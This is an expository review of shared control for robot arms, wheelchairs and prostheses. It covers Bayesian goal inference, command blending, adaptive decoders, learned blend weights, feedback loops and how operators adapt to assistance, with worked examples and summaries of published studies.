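# Mutual Adaptation Between Operators and Adaptive Robots in Shared Control

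## Shared control and its basic algorithm

In shared control, a person's commands and a machine's own commands jointly determine what a device does from moment to moment. Much of the robotics literature calls this "shared autonomy". For example, a person might use a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two cups on a table. When she pushes the stick left, a program raises its estimate of the probability that she wants the left cup and adds some leftward motion of its own, so the arm follows a mixture of the two commands. Engineers have built wheelchairs, prosthetic wrists and mobile robots that use variants of this scheme. The operator is the person who steers, whether from a distance, from inside the device or while wearing it. The assistance is the part of the motion that the machine supplies.

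Shared control goes back at least to 1963, when Goertz proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even if the operator's inputs were imprecise. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, count his design among the first instances. Some later machines also update their stored parameters as they receive data from the operator. The operator, meanwhile, learns how the device responds. When both happen, each changes what the other is learning from, which is mutual adaptation. This raises the question of whether the operator can still correct the machine, and judge it correctly, after both have changed. The basic algorithm is easiest to follow in a machine that does not learn.

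### Direct teleoperation, shared control and supervision

In direct teleoperation, the operator's inputs map straight onto the robot's motion without assistance. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, point out that the interface is commonly noisy and often has fewer degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement) than the robot. An arm that must reach a cup, turn its hand and close its fingers has more degrees of freedom than a two-axis joystick, so the operator has to control them a few at a time.

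Supervision of an autonomous machine lies at the opposite end. The operator picks a goal, perhaps by clicking on it, and the machine plans and carries out the whole motion while she watches and steps in if something goes wrong. Shared control sits between these two arrangements because the operator's and the machine's commands act on the device at the same time.

Traded control, in which operator and machine take turns, is closely related to shared control. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built such a system with two robot arms. A program estimates the operator's mood from face video, heart signals and arm movements. When signs of frustration, fatigue, stress or sadness persist for a second, it suspends the operator's commands to one arm, moves that arm along a planned path and then returns control. Terminology varies. Liang and colleagues call this shared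 autonomy, and *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) treats switching as a blend in which the machine's share of control jumps between none and all. Switching still differs from other blending in practice, because each stretch of motion comes from either the operator or the machine, whereas a blended motion combines both and the operator sees only the sum.

### The three steps

At every time step, the standard algorithm infers the user's goal, computes an assistance command and blends that command with the user's input. *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) gives a compact version adapted from Javdani and colleagues.

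Goal inference is the machine's running estimate of what the operator is trying to do, computed from her inputs. The program holds a list of possible goals, here the left cup and the right cup, with a probability for each. Bayes' rule updates the probabilities after every input:

P(goal | all inputs so far) ∝ P(latest input | goal) × P(goal | earlier inputs)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the program rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The rule needs a model of how people steer. Aronson and Short use one in which operators usually push towards their goal but sometimes make mistakes: P(u | g) ∝ exp(β × Q(u, g)). Q(u, g) scores how well the command u serves the goal g, and β sets how strongly a single command affects the program's estimate of the goal.

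In a simple case, the operator can push only left or right, and a push scores +1 if it is towards the goal and −1 if it is away from it. With β at about 0.69, an operator who wants the left cup pushes left 80 per cent of the time, and one who wants the right cup pushes left 20 per cent of the time. A push left is therefore four times as likely if the left cup is the goal. If the odds start even, one push left makes them 4 to 1 in favour of the left cup, a probability of 0.80, and a second makes them 16 to 1, or 0.94.

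These figures depend heavily on the designer's choices. Doubling β raises the estimate to 0.94 after a single push. More goals slow the inference. With six equally likely objects and the same four-to-one advantage over each of the others, the estimate reaches 0.76 after two pushes and 0.93 after three.

Javdani and colleagues estimate the operator's goal from her inputs alone, excluding the robot's own movements. If the program treated the arm's leftward drift as a sign that she wanted the left cup, it would be counting its own assistance as evidence, and its estimate of the probability of that goal would rise without any new information from her. Dragan and Srinivasa compare rules that use only the present position with rules that use the path so far. In their study, eight people steered an arm towards the farther of two objects, so a rule of "pick the nearest object" started out wrong.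 Recent systems add other signals. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) combines the direction of the joystick command with the operator's gaze. Most such models make a simplifying assumption, called stationarity, that operators give the same inputs with assistance as without it.

The program then computes the assistance command by averaging the best actions for each goal, weighted by the probability of that goal. With left as −1 and right as +1, the assistance after one push is 0.80 × (−1) + 0.20 × (+1) = −0.60. This is the expected action, without any rescaling. It is zero when the two goals are equally likely, and its size grows in proportion to the difference between their probabilities. Javdani and colleagues show the same linear growth for a hand placed directly between two goals.

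Aronson and Short instead rescale the average to unit length. On a single axis, this turns both −0.60 and −0.02 into −1, so even weak evidence for one cup would produce full-strength assistance. The two-cup example uses the unnormalised average throughout, so the assistance is stronger when the evidence is stronger.

Averaging can also help before the operator has shown which cup she wants. If both cups lie ahead of the hand, moving forward is right for either one, so the average includes the full forward motion. A program that picks one likely goal and assists only once its confidence in that goal is high would provide no help at that stage.

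The last step is the blend:

applied command = w × operator's command + (1 − w) × assistance

The blend weight w, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the operator's share of the final motion command. With w = 0.5 and the stick fully left, the applied command after the first push is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.60) = −0.80.

| Pushes left so far | Probability of the left cup | Assistance | Applied command (w = 0.5) |
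|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| 2 | 0.94 | −0.88 | −0.94 |

An operator who pushes accurately moves the arm more slowly here than in direct teleoperation, where its velocity would be −1. Shared control helps when her input is weak, noisy or missing an axis. If she let go of the stick after the first push and the program left its estimate unchanged, the arm would still move left at −0.30.

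Her push reaches the arm by two routes. Of the −0.80 in the table, −0.50 comes straight from the stick and −0.30 comes through the goal estimate. Setting w to 0 removes only the direct route. Aronson and Short tested that setting in a keyboard game, where the player's key presses changed the program's estimate of the target and the program did all the moving. The blend weight therefore understates how much an operator can influence the device, and an operator who realizes this can push the stick to change the estimate.

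### Choosing the blend weight

The weight measures the robot's share of control in some papers and the operator's in others. Dragan and Srinivasa write the blend as (1 − α)U + αP, where U is the user's input and P is the robot's prediction, so α is the robot's share. *BlenDAgger* (2026) uses the same convention. Aronson and Short use the weight for the operator's share, as does *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020). A weight of 0.8 can therefore mean a mostly manual system or a mostly automatic one.

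The formula is simple, but the weight is hard to set. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) warns that the right value depends on the task, the operator's skill and preferences, and how uncertain the machine's plan is. The mobile-robot system fixes the weight at 0.5, which its designers chose by rule of thumb. Dragan and Srinivasa tie it to confidence. One of their confidence measures is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. They call assistance timid if the machine's share stays small even at high confidence, and aggressive if it is large even at low confidence. In their 2012 study, people favoured aggressive assistance on hard tasks and were divided on easy ones. This helps explain why earlier experiments had conflicting results, with users preferring full autonomy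 for a complex planning problem in simulation and manual control for grasping objects. Dragan and Srinivasa's 2013 paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, argues that the weight should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on the particular person.

Genua and colleagues use the entropy of the goal estimate, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, scaled from 1 (all goals equally likely) to 0 (one goal certain). In their system, entropy weights two terms in an optimisation, one for following the operator and one for approaching the likely goals. If entropy were instead the operator's blend weight in the two-cup case, her share would fall from 1 before any push to 0.72 after one and 0.32 after two.

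*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) notes that averaging a safe operator command with a safe machine command can produce an unsafe path. If the operator steers left around a post and the program steers right, the average runs into the post. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that blending cannot keep the arm stuck regardless of what the operator does, except in contrived cases, such as when the assistance always exactly cancels her command. The proof guarantees that she can move the arm somewhat, but not that she can reach her target.

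Other designs do not simply average the two commands. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) contrasts blending, where the two commands run in parallel, with policy shaping, where they run in series. In policy shaping, the operator's input goes into the machine's calculation, and only the machine's output drives the robot. Javdani and colleagues compute one action that lowers the expected cost over all goals, with a penalty for straying from the operator's command.

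Assistance helped the operators in Aronson and Short's keyboard game, in which 24 players chased bubbles with a fast-moving ball. Players popped more bubbles when w fell from 1 to 0.5, and more again when it fell to 0. This was close to the best case for assistance, because the program knew where every bubble was and any bubble was an acceptable target.

People may not prefer the faster kind of assistance. In 2015, Javdani and colleagues had ten people grasp objects with their single-calculation method and with a blending method that gave no help until its confidence was high enough. The single-calculation method was faster and needed less joystick input. Participants felt more in control with the blend and leaned towards preferring it, though not by a statistically significant margin (a mean of 2.9 on a scale where 1 favoured the blend and 7 the new method). Genua and colleagues did not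 find this trade-off in 2026. Their 20 participants took 4.4 seconds on average to pick an item with their method, against 11.2 seconds with a system that takes over close to a preset goal, and rated their sense of control about equally (5.65 and 5.80 out of 7). Both samples are small, and neither study timed people without assistance, so the results only compare one kind of assistance with another.

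### Time scales of adaptation

A machine can adjust to its operator without learning anything that lasts. In the experiment of Genua and colleagues, the estimate of the operator's goal reached 90 per cent confidence in one of six objects after 2.6 seconds on average. When the operator turns to a new task, the program can start again with equal probabilities for all the goals, while β, the scoring rule and the list of goals stay the same. Genua and colleagues call their framework adaptive because the level of autonomy changes with the estimate. In stricter usage, a machine is adaptive only if its stored parameters change with use, which excludes a system that only infers the current goal with fixed parameters.

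In *BlenDAgger*, when a person steps in to correct the robot, the system executes a blend of the person's action and the robot's, then uses that blended action to retrain the robot's control program. The robot therefore begins the next attempt with a changed program. Because the blend includes the robot's own action, the robot learns partly from its own output. Liang and colleagues cite related work that first trains an assistance program on simulated movements and then refines it through use by real people. Such changes build up over sessions, and over months in devices that people keep.

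The operator learns over both ranges. She learns an internal model, which is an expectation of how the device will respond to a command. With assistance switched on, that model has to cover the arm and the program together. Aronson and Short saw people's control improve within a session of about ten minutes. Unlike the goal estimate, an internal model carries over to the next task, and further practice can keep changing it.

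| What changes | Over what time | Carries over to later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal estimate | Seconds | No |
| Operator's internal model | Minutes to months | Yes |
| Machine's stored parameters | Sessions to months | Yes |

Shared control involves feedback even if the machine stores nothing. The operator's push changes the machine's estimate, the estimate changes how the arm moves, and she adjusts her next push in response to what she sees. Dragan and Srinivasa listed this closed loop between prediction and user behaviour among the open challenges in 2013. Mutual adaptation adds a slower loop, in which the machine is retrained on her habits and she then has to learn how the retrained machine behaves.

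### Oversight

Oversight is the operator's ability to notice what the machine is doing, judge whether it is right, and override it in time. Overriding the machine means making the device do what the operator wants despite the machine's command, or stopping the device. In the two-cup case, the obvious way to override is to reverse the stick.

The program's contribution to a blended command is hard to notice. After the first push the arm moves left at −0.80, in the direction she asked for, and she can't tell from the motion that −0.30 of it came from the program. Some interfaces make the program's contribution easier to notice through touch. In the system of Liang and colleagues, the arm that the operator holds moves along with the robot while assistance is on. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bernard, 2025) has one person steer a group of simulated drones through a handle that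 pushes back in proportion to the forces keeping the group in contact. To judge the machine, the operator also needs an idea of which goal the program has selected, because the same leftward motion is right for one cup and wrong for the other.

The time an operator has to correct a wrong guess depends on how quickly the estimate settles and how quickly the arm then moves. In the system of Genua and colleagues, a pick took 4.4 seconds on average, and the estimate passed 90 per cent after an average of 2.6 seconds. An operator would therefore have about 1.8 seconds to notice a high-confidence guess, decide that it was wrong and act. This figure is rough because it is the difference between two averages.

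## How the machine adapts to the operator

An adaptive machine may store the average muscle signal for each of the operator's gestures, recordings of how she carried out earlier tasks, or a table of how much control to leave her at each point in a corridor. It updates this information with new data as she uses the machine.

The data a robot uses to adapt seldom include a direct record of what the operator wanted. A joystick log records that the operator pushed left, but not whether the push was deliberate, a slip or a reaction to something the robot had just done. Designers therefore add an assumption about the operator's intentions, and if it is wrong, the robot adapts to intentions the operator did not have.

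### Re-estimating a decoder

A decoder turns muscle or brain signals into commands for a device. Muscle signals at the skin change when the sensors slip, or when the wearer tires or contracts her muscles differently, so decoders often become less accurate with prolonged use. She can recalibrate the decoder by making a series of gestures on request, but this is tedious, and people make gestures differently during a task. Campbell, Eddy and colleagues (2024), in *Context-informed incremental learning improves both the performance and resilience of myoelectric control*, tested decoders that update during use instead.

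Their participants wore an armband with eight sensors and moved a cursor with four gestures: bending the wrist one way or the other for left and right, and opening or closing the hand for up and down. The decoder stored the mean signal for each gesture and for rest, together with a measure of how the signals varied around that mean. Ten times a second, it matched the last 200 milliseconds of signal to one of the five. Every ten seconds, the program updated the means:

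new mean = (1 − a) × old mean + a × mean of the latest batch

a = 0.1n / (N + 0.1n)

Here n is the number of new samples of the gesture and N is the number collected for it so far. A ten-second batch yields about 100 samples, or 20 per gesture if all five are equally common. As N grows from 20 to 200, a falls from about 0.09 to about 0.01, so the decoder changes quickly at first and slowly later. Campbell and colleagues chose ten-second batches after pilot tests, as a compromise between the best updates and giving people time to get used to the changing controls.

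The rule needs each sample labelled with the gesture the person intended. The most reliable way to get this label is to tell the person what to do. Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, did this with two people with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs), who controlled a robot arm through electrodes implanted in the brain. The researchers fitted a new decoder each day in two steps. First, the computer moved the arm to known targets while the person tried to control it, and a regression related the firing rate on each recording channel to the arm's velocity. This took 10 to 15 minutes. The person then steered with that first decoder, while the computer removed any part of the command that did not point directly towards or away from the target. The researchers fitted a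 second decoder to the new data and used it for the rest of the session.

The known targets supply good labels only while the person is following instructions. In the second step, the computer also corrects her sideways errors while recording her brain signals, so she sees the arm keep to a straight line. Later she has to steer without that correction.

During ordinary use nobody sets the targets, so many systems use the decoder's own output as the label. If the decoder classifies a signal as "right" with high confidence, the program labels the signal "right" and uses it to update the decoder. This works while the decoder is mostly correct. In their first experiment, Campbell and colleagues gave 11 people a decoder trained on one second of data per gesture. Two minutes of self-training raised its accuracy from 66 to 79 per cent.

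A simplified example shows how the method fails. Suppose the decoder uses a single number, with "left" centred on −1 and "right" on +1, and reads anything above 0 as "right". The armband then slips and adds 1.5 to every reading, which puts left gestures at 0.5 and right gestures at 2.5. The decoder reads both as "right", and the program stores them under that label. If the two gestures are equally common, the stored mean for "right" drifts from 1 towards 1.5, while the "left" mean stays at −1 because it gets no new samples. The boundary halfway between the means moves from 0 towards 0.25, so left gestures are still read as "right" however long the process runs. With correct labels, the means would move towards 0.5 and 2.5 and the boundary towards 1.5, which would separate the gestures again.

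Campbell and colleagues created a real version of this slip by having 21 people rotate the armband by 45 degrees, or about one sensor. They compared self-training with training on labels taken from the task. The task was a cursor game with a visible target, so the program could treat movements towards the target as correct and movements away from it as mistakes. After a mistake, it replaced the label with whichever correct direction best matched the signal. Each method had five minutes to adapt.

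| Source of labels | Accuracy after the slip | People who regained usable control |
|---|---|---|
| No updating | 48% | – |
| Decoder's own confident output | 45% | 5 of 21 |
| Movements towards the target | 63% | 14 of 21 |
| Corrected mistakes | 73% | 21 of 21 |
| Both kinds of movement | 80% | 21 of 21 |

Accuracy was 88 per cent before the slip. Learning only from successes did not work for a third of the participants, partly because a cursor stuck in one direction produces few successes. Task labels can also be wrong. If the target lies up and to the left, and the decoder turns an intended "left" into "up", the cursor still gets closer, so the program stores the error as a success.

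With labels from both kinds of movement, people controlled the cursor better after adaptation than before the slip (0.61 against 0.50 bits per second, a measure that combines speed with the difficulty of the target). Practice may explain part of this gain, because the test before the slip always came first. The game also gave the program the exact position of the target, which a prosthesis in a kitchen would have only if cameras or other sensors provided it.

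The person can also learn during calibration. Igual and Igual (2024), in *Simultaneous Three-Degrees-of-Freedom Prosthetic Control*, let people see the decoder's output while the program was still fitting it, so that both the person and the decoder could adjust. Ten able-bodied people and three with limb deficiencies took part. The protocol with feedback gave the best results overall. With the improved training, the average completion rate for three simultaneous movements, the hardest case, rose from 53 to 65 per cent. That training also added targets that combined several movements, so the feedback may account for only part of the gain.

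### Learning from repeated tasks

A machine with a fixed list of goals cannot help with a task that isn't on the list, and it may get in the way. If the list contains only two cups and the operator steers towards the fridge, the machine treats her commands as mistakes and pulls the arm back towards a cup, however often she tries. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) presents a method that starts without a list and learns how to assist from the operator's earlier uses of the robot.

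The robot stores each interaction as a sequence of pairs, each consisting of the arm's position and the command that the operator gave there. When she begins a new interaction, the method works in three steps:

1. One program condenses her inputs so far into a short numerical code for the task.
2. A second program, trained to reproduce her past behaviour, takes the code and the arm's position and outputs an assistance command.
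3. A third program, called a discriminator, measures how closely the current interaction resembles earlier ones and sets the blend weight.

The operator's share of control, w, falls when the interaction looks familiar and rises towards 1 when it does not. For example, the first few times an operator opens a fridge, she does all the steering. After several repetitions, the robot recognizes the start of the movement and automates part of it. SARI learns from every interaction, whether the task is old or new, while some earlier systems had separate phases for assisting and for learning a new task.

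A likely failure is that the robot mistakes a new task for a familiar one. If the operator reaches for a cup beside the fridge handle, her movement begins as it would if she were opening the fridge, and the robot may help her open it until her inputs clearly diverge. Jonnavittula and colleagues prove that the arm's worst-case error has a bound, which depends on how variable her commands are and how similar the current task is to those the robot has learned. In three user studies, the method matched existing approaches on known tasks and outperformed them on new ones. The third study was a pilot with one disabled person who regularly operates a wheelchair-mounted arm.

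The system in *ASHA* (2022) uses reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions and adjusts its parameters to obtain more reward instead of copying past movements. Twelve people used their gaze to make a simulated robot flip light switches, open a shelf door or turn a valve. The system took in 128 numbers describing the person's gaze as seen by a webcam, and it output a torque for each of seven joints. Rewards were sparse, so most movements received no feedback.

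After less than ten minutes of training during use, the system had learned the mapping, and most participants succeeded more often with it than with a non-adaptive interface. It also adjusted to changes in lighting, head position and the set of tasks. Sparse rewards do not directly identify which movement helped, so reinforcement learning usually needs many attempts. Campbell and colleagues chose their task labels partly to spare users this repetition.

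In the *ASHA* study, some people looked straight at the target, others looked at distant parts of the screen to indicate different targets, and some exaggerated their gaze to correct the robot. The exaggerated glances were responses to what the robot had just done, so the program was learning signals that people were adjusting at the same time.

### Learning the blend weight

A machine can also learn how much control to leave to the operator. *Shared Control of an Electric Wheelchair Considering Physical Functions and Driving Motivation* (Xi and Shino, 2020) describes such a system for people with severe physical impairments. These users cannot manage a tight turn with too little help, but their remaining abilities may decline from disuse if they get too much. The system uses separate blend weights for forward speed and turning. Each weight is the user's share of the command, and a route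 planner supplies the rest.

The machine stores a table of values. Each entry belongs to a place in the corridor (a 20-centimetre square and a rough heading) and a particular pair of weights, and it estimates the future reward from using those weights there. Ten times a second, the program picks a pair, favouring high values but sometimes trying others. It then updates the entry with a standard reinforcement-learning rule called Sarsa:

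Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + 0.05 × [R + 0.8 × Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)]

S is the current place, A is the chosen pair of weights, R is the reward, and S′ and A′ are the next place and pair. If the current entry is 2, the reward is −1 and the next entry is 5, the bracket is −1 + 4 − 2 = 1, and the current entry rises to 2.05.

The reward increases as the chair moves towards the goal and decreases when its speed changes abruptly. A penalty that grows as the user's share of control shrinks encourages the program to keep her involved. The reward also includes a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for collisions. In simulations, the weights settled after about ten drives with 20-centimetre squares and after more than 30 with 10-centimetre squares. With 30-centimetre squares, they had not settled after 50 drives.

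Ten volunteers with simulated impairments then drove a virtual wheelchair along a corridor and round a left turn. In one condition, a restraint limited how far the thumb could push left. In the other, software tripled the steering input if the volunteer held a firm turn for more than 0.3 seconds. By the seventh drive, one volunteer with the restraint had lost most of the control over turning from 2.7 seconds after the start, but kept most of the control over speed.

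Seven volunteers changed their steering as the weights changed. The other three kept steering the same way, and the planner gradually took over until the ride resembled autonomous driving. Some of these passive users still reported that they were controlling the chair.

A learned blend weight can go wrong with passive users. The machine's share grows because the user steers poorly, which gives her less reason to steer better. The penalty for a small user share counteracts this, but the designers choose its strength. Xi and Shino suggest strengthening it for turning, so that users get more practice. They did not compare the learned weights with fixed ones, so it is hard to say how much the learning helped. The table covers positions on a single course, so a different corridor would need new values.

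Bowman and Zhang (2023), in *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation*, base the weight on an estimate of the operator's willingness to accept help. They set it separately for each of the arm's three directions of movement and three rotations. With a single weight, the robot takes nearly all the control near the goal, even if the operator agrees with the hand's position but still wants to turn it. For each dimension, their program calculates two candidate values for the robot's share: P(R) from the robot's position and P(H) from the operator's hand. The actual share lies between them:

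robot's share = P(H) + B × (P(R) − P(H))

B is the operator's estimated willingness, from 0 to 1. If P(H) is 0.3 and P(R) is 0.8, the robot's share rises from 0.3 for an unwilling operator to 0.8 for a fully willing one, so w falls from 0.7 to 0.2.

The program calculates B by comparing the operator's current and previous movements with the robot's planned motion and with an average over her past attempts. Only that average carries over between tasks, and the designers set the other parameters by hand. Ten people used the system to move kitchen utensils into a bin. They finished faster than with a single weight, and the arm's motion agreed with theirs more often. The success rate was also higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.092). Inferring B from movement can mislead, because an operator who stops turning the hand when she is satisfied can produce the same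 low value as one who stops because she cannot manage the rotation.

Estimates of skill can go out of date too. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 system that classified operators by measures such as completion time and command frequency, then adjusted the robot's autonomy to support their weaker areas. The system did not account for operators improving with practice.

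### Recent systems that are fixed in use

Some recent systems accommodate different operators without learning from them during use. To train *Adaptor*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) added random noise to expert demonstrations to imitate the different ways people steer, and reduced each path to a few key points, such as the moment of grasping. A model already trained on images, language and robot actions then learned to recover the expert's movements from these altered paths. In use, the operator demonstrates the task, often only in part, and the robot carries it out alone.

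Eleven people tried Adaptor on six tasks with two-armed robots. On a simulated insertion task, the success rate was 67 per cent with Adaptor, 33 per cent with manual control and 42 per cent with an earlier assistance method. Adaptor's advantage over manual control shrank considerably with practice, mostly because people got better at manual control. Across tasks, people succeeded 83 per cent of the time with Adaptor and 38 per cent without it after 30 minutes of practice, compared with 95 and 83 per cent after 120 minutes.

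Adaptor scored best on nine of ten satisfaction measures, all except perceived safety. Liu and colleagues attribute the safety result to the operator's inability to intervene while the robot works alone, a phase closer to supervision than to shared control.

In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that keeps the operator in control throughout. Their program adds a small correction to each of the operator's commands instead of averaging it with a command of its own. They trained the program by reinforcement learning in simulation, with a simple stand-in for the human operator. The stand-in retrieved commands from less than five minutes of recorded steering and added random variation. They then used the program with 16 people without training it further. It improved success rates on assembly tasks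 with clearances under a millimetre, by up to 30 per cent for threading a nut.

In simulation, the program's performance can depend heavily on the simulated operator. In nut threading, task progress on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.81 with the simulated operator used in training, but only 0.21 with another that imitated human data in a different way. Without help, the two averaged 0.16 and 0.03, respectively. But the program reduced a simulated expert's progress at inserting a peg from 0.99 to 0.93.

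| System | What it stores about the operator | When this changes |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | Mean and spread of muscle signals | Every ten seconds in the game, but not in the final tests |
| Downey and colleagues | Relation between brain signals and velocity | In daily calibration, then fixed for the session |
| Jonnavittula and colleagues | Past positions and commands | With each interaction |
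| *ASHA* | Mapping from gaze to joint torques | During use |
| Xi and Shino | Value of each blend weight at each place | During training drives, until the values settle |
| Bowman and Zhang | Average of past attempts | With each attempt |
| Liu and colleagues | Nothing about the current operator | Fixed after training |
| Sha and colleagues | A few minutes of steering, used to train the program | Fixed after training |

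### Errors that confirm themselves

Machines that learn during use are vulnerable to feedback loops because their data come from an operator who is already responding to them. In the decoder example, a wrong label changes the stored mean, which makes the same wrong label more likely next time. The other two mechanisms can produce similar loops.

SARI stores only the operator's commands, so it does not train directly on its own output. However, the robot's help still affects her commands. If the arm is already pulling the fridge door open, she may ease off the joystick, and the robot then records a weak command when she wanted full motion. Unless the designers correct for this, a program trained to copy her commands could learn to pull less firmly. In the wheelchair, a user who stops steering because the planner is doing it for her produces much the same data as one who cannot steer, and in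 either case the program can respond by increasing the planner's share of control.

Keeping the program fixed avoids these loops, but it leaves the program tied to how people behaved when the designers collected the data. Sha and colleagues assume stationarity, meaning that people steer the same way with assistance as without it. They acknowledge this as a limitation, because people may develop new strategies once the program is helping, and they suggest updating the stand-in during use. The new data would come from assisted operators, however, which brings back the risk of learning from the program's own effects. Whether the process settles also depends on how the operator learns, which researchers try to describe with formal models of two learners.

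Independent evidence about what the operator wants can break the loop. In the armband experiment, the target's position provided this evidence, and everyone regained control when the program used it to correct mistakes. For the wheelchair, an occasional drive with the planner off would help show whether a passive user cannot steer or has only stopped trying.

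## How the operator adapts to the machine

People learn how an unfamiliar device behaves by using it, comparing the result with what they expected, and correcting the expectation. For example, a wheelchair user who leaves the turns to the planner has learned that her chair will turn without her input.

### Internal models

Pierella, Casadio and colleagues (2019), in *The dynamics of motor learning through the formation of internal models*, studied this process in six healthy people who learned from scratch to move a cursor with their shoulders and upper arms. The interface turned eight body signals into two cursor coordinates, so many different postures put the cursor in the same place, and each person had to find postures that worked. The mapping stayed fixed, and no program assisted them.

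Pierella and colleagues describe the learning with two internal models. The forward model predicts where a posture will put the cursor, and the inverse model chooses a posture for a desired cursor position. Each has its own error:

Ĥ ← Ĥ + ε × (p − Ĥq) × qᵀ

G ← G − η × Ĥᵀ × (p − u) × uᵀ

The matrices Ĥ and G are the forward and inverse models, q is the vector of body signals, p is the final cursor position, u is the target, and the superscript T means "transposed". The first line uses the gap between the actual and predicted positions to correct the forward model. The second uses Ĥ and the cursor's distance from the target to correct the inverse model. An operator whose cursor lands too far left has to know which movement would have taken it further right, so a poor forward model can lead her to correct in the wrong direction.

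People needed 172 trials on average to land reliably within the target's one-centimetre radius, and their errors shrank roughly exponentially. Simulated learners using these rules produced similar curves, but Pierella and colleagues had tuned each simulation to the person it imitated, which weakens the match as evidence. A version that learned the forward model first and the inverse model afterwards fitted less well.

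Assistance makes the forward model harder to learn. In the two-cup example, suppose the operator's blend weight is 0.5 and she pushes left twice, then right three times:

| Push | Probability of the left cup | Arm without assistance | Arm with assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.80 | −1 | −0.80 |
| Left | 0.94 | −1 | −0.94 |
| Right | 0.80 | +1 | +0.20 |
| Right | 0.50 | +1 | +0.50 |
| Right | 0.20 | +1 | +0.80 |

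Without assistance, a full push always moves the arm at full speed, so the operator has only one number to learn. With assistance, the same push to the right moves the arm at a speed of 0.20, then 0.50, then 0.80. To predict these changes, she has to keep track of the program's estimate of her goal, which she cannot see.

*Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) treats the assistance as a dynamical system that the operator has to control along with the robot. In the cup example, the state of that system is the odds between the cups. Each push left multiplies the odds in favour of the left cup by four, and each push right divides them by four. If the operator holds the stick left for ten steps, she has to hold it right for another ten to bring the program back to even odds.

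Some designers try to make the combined system easier to learn. In *User-customizable Shared Control for Robot Teleoperation via Virtual Reality*, Luo, Zolotas and colleagues let operators customize how control is divided, arguing that an automatic division can confuse novices. In *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025), the robot carries out a movement it learned from two demonstrations, and the user corrects it with her wheelchair joystick. The designers want each joystick direction to have a consistent meaning throughout the task, so that she doesn't have to guess what a push to the right will do.

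### The stationarity assumption

To infer an operator's goal, the program needs a model of how people push the controls for each possible goal, such as reaching the left cup. Designers usually base this model on how people use the device without assistance. They assume that people push the same way with assistance (the stationarity assumption).

Assuming that the operator's inputs don't depend on the assistance saves a great deal of work. The designer can calculate the best way to reach each cup using the arm without assistance, and the program can then score every push against those solutions. The assumption also avoids a circular problem, as Aronson and Short point out in their study of user adaptation. If the operator's inputs do depend on the assistance, the program has to predict how she will respond to its help before it can interpret her inputs, but the help it gives depends on that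 interpretation.

However, the assumption requires her to ignore the difference between what she expected the arm to do and what it did, which is the error that drives motor learning. Suppose she wants the left cup, has pushed left twice and finds the arm approaching too fast, so she taps right to slow it. On an unassisted arm, she could have slowed down by easing off the stick, and a push right would normally mean she wanted to go right. The program therefore lowers its estimate of the probability that she wants the left cup from 0.94 to 0.80, although her goal has not changed.

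Designers still rely on the assumption, as Sha and colleagues did in 2026. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) drops a different idealization, common in game theory, that the operator and robot each act on a correct model of the other. Real operators may have an incomplete or wrong model of the robot because they have limited experience or information, or cannot compute what the robot computes. The proposed controller therefore estimates how the operator is behaving and adjusts to that. Its task is to bring a system to one known resting state, so it does not have to work out which of several goals the operator has in mind.

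### The bubble-popping study

Aronson and Short tested the stationarity assumption with their keyboard game. Each of the 24 players used the arrow keys to steer a spiked ball in three 60-second sessions, each at a different blend weight: 1 (direct control), 0.5, and 0 (full machine control). The ball crossed the width of the window in under two-thirds of a second, too fast to steer precisely without help. Up to six bubbles drifted at a time.

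The order of the settings was balanced across players, so practice did not favour any one setting. The bubbles followed the same paths in every session, rotated by 90 degrees to hide the repetition. After each session, the players described their strategies in writing, and two raters sorted the answers into themes.

Scores rose with each increase in assistance, and the rise was highly significant. With a blend weight of 0.5, players pressed keys for about as long as in direct control but changed direction less often. They spent less time pressing keys only under full machine control (a weight of 0), where they also changed direction even less often.

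The written answers help explain why. The table shows how many of the 24 players gave each kind of answer, and one player could give several.

| Strategy | Direct control (w = 1) | Assistance (w = 0.5) | Full machine control (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific tactic, such as moving along diagonals | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Active control | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Aiming at clusters of bubbles | 7 | 11 | 0 |
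| Steering in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Following the robot | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Random input | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Minimal input | 0 | 2 | 8 |

At 0.5, many players settled into choosing a region of the screen and leaving the fine aiming to the program. One reported no longer caring about accuracy. This division of labour is sensible because the program is fast and precise over short distances, and it may account for part of the higher score.

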